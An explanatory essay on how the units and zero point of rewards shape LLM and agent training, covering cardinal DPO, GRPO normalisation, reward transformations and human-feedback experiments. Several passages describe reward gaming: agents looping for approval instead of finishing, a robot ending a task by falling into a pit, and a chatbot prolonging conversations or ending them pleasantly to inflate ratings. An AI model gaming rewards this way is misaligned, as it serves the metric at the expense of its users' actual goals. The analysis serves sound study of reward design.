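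Training compares rewards across prompts. An adjustment that improves a chatbot's poems may make its medical answers worse, and training favours the adjustment if the reward gained on poems exceeds the reward lost on medical answers. The outcome therefore depends on how the unit of reward for poems compares with the unit for medical answers.

### Which relabellings leave the best model unchanged

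The average reward of a model π is

J(π) = Σ ρ(x)·π(y|x)·r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts x and answers y. Here ρ(x) is how often prompt x comes up, π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers it with y, and r(x, y) is the reward.

Suppose a developer replaces r(x, y) with a·r(x, y) + b(x), where a is positive and the same for all prompts, but b can vary by prompt. Every model answers the same prompts, and b(x) doesn't depend on the response, so each model's average reward J becomes a·J plus the same constant. The ranking of the models therefore doesn't change.

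Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no other relabelling always preserves the order of models. Suppose two reward functions, r and r′, put all possible models in the same order by their average rewards, J and J′. A model that answers like π₁ on a share λ of occasions and like π₂ on the rest has an average reward of λ·J(π₁) + (1 − λ)·J(π₂), and the same holds for J′. Only a straight-line relation between J and J′ is consistent with all such mixtures, so J′ = a·J + c. The average of r′ − a·r is therefore c for every model. If r′ − a·r were higher for one answer to a prompt than for another, a model could raise this average by switching to that answer, so r′ − a·r can depend only on the prompt.

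A developer can therefore add 10 to the rewards for all poems, but cannot safely multiply them by 3:

| Rewards | Model P: medical answer, poem | Model Q: medical answer, poem | Average for P | Average for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 added to poems | 4, 11 | 2, 12 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Poems multiplied by 3 | 4, 3 | 2, 6 | 3.5 | 4 |

P gives the better medical answer and Q the better poem in every row, but the best model changes in the last row. Tripling the rewards for poems has the same effect on the ranking as making poems three times as common relative to medical questions.

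The usual training of a reward model doesn't keep the units of reward equal across prompts. People compare answers to the same prompt, so the data contain no comparison between an improvement in a poem and an improvement in a medical answer. The Bradley-Terry unit depends on the noise in people's choices, so it will differ between poems and medical answers if people judge one kind less consistently.

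Unequal units matter because a model has limited capacity and is penalised for straying from the starting model, so it cannot give the best answer to every prompt. If it could, it would have the highest average whatever the units. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a chatbot. The overall loss fell, but on 27 of the comparisons it ended higher than it began. They see this as evidence that training improves a model on some prompts at the expense of others, although some of the increases could be ordinary failures to generalise.

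The penalty also makes the size of the common factor matter. If a developer doubles every reward and leaves the penalty alone, the penalty has half as much influence and the chatbot moves further from its starting point. The trained system stays the same only if the developer doubles the penalty too.

### Why wins alone cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that an algorithm that learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better cannot pick the best available model for every possible set of models and every possible preference, no matter how many comparisons it receives.

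The proof needs only two models, P and Q, and two developers. Both developers prefer P's medical answer and Q's poem. The first wants P because she cares more about the medical answer, and the second wants Q because he cares more about the poem. They would still label every pair of answers identically, so an algorithm given only the labels must recommend the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong one.

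The theorem assumes that each developer's preferences between models satisfy axioms like those for choices between gambles, with prompts in place of uncertain events. These axioms imply that a model's value is a sum over prompts, so its answer to one prompt cannot affect how much its answer to another is worth. A developer who wants a chatbot to give two customers the same advice has preferences that violate these axioms, because the value of each answer depends on the other. A sum of separate rewards for each answer cannot express this preference, even with perfect measurements of liking.

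The theorem does not establish how often an algorithm will choose badly. If one model gives the better answer to every prompt, wins are enough to identify it. The theorem also assumes that each preference is fixed, so the same pair always gets the same label. If people's choices varied with equal noise for every pair, a developer could estimate distances from how often each answer won.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that people can notice a trivial mistake as reliably as a dangerous one, and that most datasets contain each pair only once. Both objections are sound. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the differences in value that annotators report do not follow a logistic curve. This argument is less convincing, because the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise when people judge the same pair repeatedly, and places no restriction on how the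 true differences vary from pair to pair.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To compare improvements on different prompts, Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If w is this amount, the reward model minimises

(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) − w)².

Payments can be added together in a way that feelings of liking cannot, and dollars can measure the value of both a better poem and a better medical answer. If money has constant value to the annotator, an improvement worth $5 to her is worth as much as five improvements worth $1 each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that under this assumption, and with enough data, training on payments always finds the best available model.

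They collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Annotators said that stating an amount made each comparison take about 6 to 10 per cent longer. The researchers then used the payments to modify direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer has a high reward if the chatbot has become much more likely to give it than the starting model was. Ordinary DPO uses only the winner of each comparison, while the modified version, cardinal DPO, trains the chatbot to make the difference in reward match the payment.

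The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could say which model she preferred overall. She also chose between the two answers to each prompt and stated her payments. In effect, DPO picked the model that won on more prompts, while cardinal DPO picked the one with the larger total payment. Cardinal DPO picked a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO.

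The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both methods counted as right when the annotator had no preference, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that adding up payments for single answers can predict a preference between small sets of answers. But the same person gave the payments and the overall preference, so she may have added up her own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the procedure in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

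They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with each method:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

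Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which differences were important and which concerned substance or style. Cardinal DPO was right about equally often overall but more often when the difference was important, which fits the theory. It did worse on style, a reasonable trade-off if style matters less.

However, guessing would give about 50 per cent on the first measure, so neither method had learned much. The researchers report no significance tests for these results. Changing the strength of the penalty had a larger effect than changing the method. With a weaker penalty, the overall figures were 50 per cent for DPO and 65 per cent for cardinal DPO. With a stronger penalty, both fell to 34 per cent, which is worse than guessing. On Arena-Hard, both chatbots lost more than 94 per cent of the time.

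#### Whether money is a good common unit

Five annotators supplied all the payments, and each training example came from only one of them. On a separate set of shared examples, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's payments by their standard deviation to put the annotators on a common scale. They argue that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. That is true if the constant is the same for everyone, but each of the five annotators had a different one, and each judged different pairs. If one annotator judged the medical prompts and another the poems, the division would make improvements in poems vary as much as improvements in medical answers, even if they mattered much less. Even with randomly assigned prompts, the division assumes, as z-scores do, that liking varies by the same amount for everyone.

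The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that such payments do not differ greatly from real ones. If people overstated all their payments by the same factor, it would do no harm, because only the common unit would change. But training would be distorted if people exaggerated more about serious subjects, perhaps because a low price for correct medical advice sounds callous.

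The assumption that money has constant value seems reasonable for a choice between spending $1 and $5. It is harder to defend for an answer that prevents a fatal overdose, because nobody can pay more than they have. For some judgements in the dataset, annotators assigned one reference improvement a value of 1 and judged the others relative to it, instead of naming a payment. These judgements rely on people being able to judge ratios of liking, an assumption that payments were meant to avoid.

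### Dividing by the spread of rewards within a prompt

Developers also change the units during training, sometimes without intending to. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the chatbot writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm then replaces the reward Rᵢ of each answer with

(Rᵢ − mean) / σ,

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from that group alone. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely. Subtracting the mean is harmless because it works like b(x). But dividing by σ gives every prompt its own unit.

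*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticised this division for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The paper's version, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

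Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate what the division does when a program marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The update for a prompt moves the chatbot towards its right answers and away from its wrong ones. The size of this move is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. For groups of eight answers:

| Right answers | Update with division (σ) | Update without division (σ²) |
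|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since a developer can rescale all the updates together. A prompt with one right answer gets 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split one with the division, and 44 per cent without it.

Some descriptions of this bias are therefore too strong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods, claims that GRPO puts the most weight on prompts that are almost decided and very little on contested ones. A single right answer among eight does get an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer in an even split. But there is only one right answer, and the update for the whole prompt is smaller than for an evenly split one.

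For very large groups, the division makes GRPO maximise the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p, where p is the probability of a right answer. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and co-authors. Suppose a developer can raise p either from 50 to 60 per cent on one prompt or from 1 to 8 per cent on another. The first change raises average accuracy more, since it adds 10 points instead of 7, but it adds only 0.20 to the GRPO objective, while the second adds 0.37.

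The effect is weaker in the small groups that developers commonly use. In the large-group limit, a rise of one percentage point in the success rate counts 2.3 times as much at 5 per cent as at 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick's formulas imply a factor of only about 1.3 for groups of eight. At a success rate of 5 per cent, about two thirds of such groups contain no right answer, so they have no effect on training.

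The extra weight on hard prompts is a mistake if the developer values every right answer equally, because average accuracy is then the correct objective and the division distorts it. A developer who cares more about problems that the chatbot usually fails may prefer the extra weight. In a simplified simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while the version without the division stalled. But the division also adds weight to prompts that the chatbot almost always answers correctly, which is harder to justify.

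Reward model scores raise a further problem, because they can differ even when the answers are about equally good. If eight answers score between 2.00 and 2.02, dividing by σ makes these trivial differences as large as the difference between a safe dose and a fatal one. Like dividing by a rater's range, this treats a narrow spread as a small unit, even when the spread is narrow because the answers barely differ.

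*EFRame* (2025) describes a version of this problem in training that combines several rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a short one earns another 0.01. If all eight answers are right and half are short, σ is 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. Right and wrong answers get the same advantages when half the group is right. If all eight are wrong and half are short, the short wrong answers also get an advantage of 1. *EFRame* therefore used only right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

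A developer who needs to control the overall size of the updates can instead divide by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of prompts, so that all the prompts share one unit. Liu and colleagues note that this is more common in reinforcement learning.

They also found that GRPO divides by the length of each answer, so each word in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each word in a short one. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. In their experiments, it kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer and maintained accuracy. Because they removed the two divisions together, this result does not show how much the unequal units had mattered.

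### Transforming rewards before adding them

Developers can also change the spacing of rewards on purpose. In 2024, when many of them trained chatbots on separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked how to combine the scores, since comparisons alone do not determine which increasing function of the rewards to add up. They proposed subtracting a reference value c from the reward and using

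ln σ(r − c),

where σ is now the Bradley-Terry probability function, not a standard deviation.

This curve is nearly straight for poor answers and nearly flat for good ones. Raising a reward from 2 below the reference to the reference adds 1.43, while raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. Training therefore gains much more from improving a bad answer than from raising the score of a good one. Raising a score that is already high may only exploit a flaw in the reward model.

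The transformation can also reverse a comparison between two answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness minus c | Harmlessness minus c | Raw total | Transformed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −3 | 3 | −3.05 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.63 |

With raw rewards, A's great helpfulness makes up for its harm. After the transformation, B wins because it is acceptable in both respects. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the two probabilities, so an answer scores well only if both are reasonably high.

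Wang and colleagues trained chatbots to be helpful and harmless, and reported substantial improvements over adding untransformed rewards. Since the transformation is not of the form a·r + b(x), it changes which model is best even when there is only one reward model. The developer's choice of c determines where extra quality stops mattering. The order of the answers cannot show whether that choice is right, but information about how much people value the improvements could.

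### Approval at every step

When a system acts repeatedly, its rewards add up over time as well as across prompts. Every model answers the same prompts, but one way of acting may take more steps than another. The choice of zero on the reward scale then affects how their totals compare, as it does whenever totals include different numbers of rewards.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied this problem with people who trained simple agents by pressing one key for approval, worth 1, and another for disapproval, worth −1. The agent learned to predict this feedback and chose actions to maximize it.

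People give more approval than disapproval. In two earlier experiments, where people trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave mostly positive feedback.

Adding rewards over time can go wrong, for example when a robot has to walk to a goal 19 steps away. The trainer gives 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. Walking straight to the goal earns 19 and ends the task, while stepping forward and back forever earns 1 every two steps, so the total has no limit. If future rewards are discounted by 1 per cent per step (γ = 0.99), the endless path is worth about 50 and the direct one about 17. The robot will avoid the goal, even though the trainer approved of every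 step towards it. If the same feedback were scored as 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the robot would walk straight there.

Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. They took feedback models from 19 trainers of the simulated car and used each to train new agents with different values of γ. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance on the task with no discounting (γ = 1), and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents trained at γ = 1 were still succeeding at the objective the researchers had given them, since every model gave its agent more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where the agent maximizes only its next reward.

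The original trainers had worked with agents that considered only the next reward, so they had no chance to adapt. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained a robot live to find water in a small maze, with γ set to one of five values. Performance again fell as γ rose. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 contained a positive circuit. Most trainers at the two highest values of γ gave more disapproval than approval, which suggests that some had learned to compensate. But half of the trainers who gave mostly disapproval still created a positive circuit.

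#### Two ways to make the robot finish

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the robot considers only the next reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards then makes no difference, because every action earns exactly one of them. But the trainer has to teach every move, since the robot never considers where its moves lead.

Knox and Stone's other remedy is to send the robot back to the start when it reaches the goal and let it keep earning approval, so that finishing no longer ends its rewards. In the example above, walking to the goal repeatedly earns 1 per step, while stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per step, so the robot walks to the goal. Adding a constant to every reward raises both rates equally and doesn't change that choice.

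Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents now did about equally well at all values of γ below 1. Those with γ = 0.99 seemed to have learned where the goal was, not just which moves to copy. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path for successfully trained agents, nine of the 19 with γ = 0.99 still reached the goal, but none with γ below 0.9 did.

The remedy worked less well for a planning method that mostly considers places near the robot, as methods for more complex tasks often must. This method initially assumed that every place was worth 0. Since most feedback was positive, familiar places soon looked better than unexplored ones, and the robot stayed near them. Knox and Stone suggest that starting from an estimate of the average reward might help, but they did not test this.

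Making all the feedback negative would also encourage a robot to finish, but by any available means. If a maze has a pit near the start and falling in ends the task, the robot may go into the pit. Adding up feedback requires a meaningful zero, and trainers don't specify one when they press "approve" or "disapprove".

A chatbot trained to maximise the sum of a user's 1-to-5 ratings of each turn could likewise learn to prolong conversations. Treating the next user's conversation as a continuation would remove the penalty for finishing, as restarting did for the robot. The chatbot would then maximise its average rating per turn, so it might avoid asking a necessary but dull question that would lower the average.

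### When momentary ratings can be added

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what would justify adding up feelings over time. They start with a person's pleasure or discomfort at each moment and ask how good the whole experience was. Their conditions are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutral stretches | Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged |
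| Better moments | Improving any moment never makes the total worse |
| Separate periods | Replacing one period with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after |
| Equal steps | Raising two experiences by the same amount for the same length of time does not change which is better |

The first three conditions need only the order of the momentary ratings and a true neutral point. They imply that the total is a sum over time of v(u), where u is the momentary rating and v is a function that never decreases and equals 0 at the neutral point. However, v could still stretch or compress the steps between ratings. Adding the fourth condition makes v a straight line, so the ratings themselves can be summed.

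The rating scale must also keep the same meaning throughout. The condition on separate periods is plausible only if each rating includes the effects of earlier events. A third explanation of the same point may annoy a user because of the first two, so the rating for that turn has to reflect the annoyance. Kahneman and colleagues' argument supports a sum that weights early and late moments equally, so it does not justify the discounted sum in reinforcement learning, which gives later moments less weight.

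They think people can recognise a neutral point, and compare it with the feeling of being neither hot nor cold. They regard that feeling as the same even though different water temperatures may produce it. The Norwegian slider study gives some reason for caution, since a minority of people seemed to place neutral near their usual mood. Someone whose usual mood is pleasant would then count pleasant time as worth nothing.

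Asking for one rating of the whole experience avoids the need to sum, but such ratings largely ignore how long the experience lasted. In one experiment, 32 people went through two trials. In one, they held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

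Kahneman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people tend to judge an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its end. In a study of patients undergoing a colonoscopy, this average correlated at 0.67 with their overall ratings, while the length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03. These were short experiences in which people had little to do, so conversations may differ. If the tendency carries over, a chatbot trained on one rating per conversation could learn to end a long and frustrating exchange with a pleasant turn.
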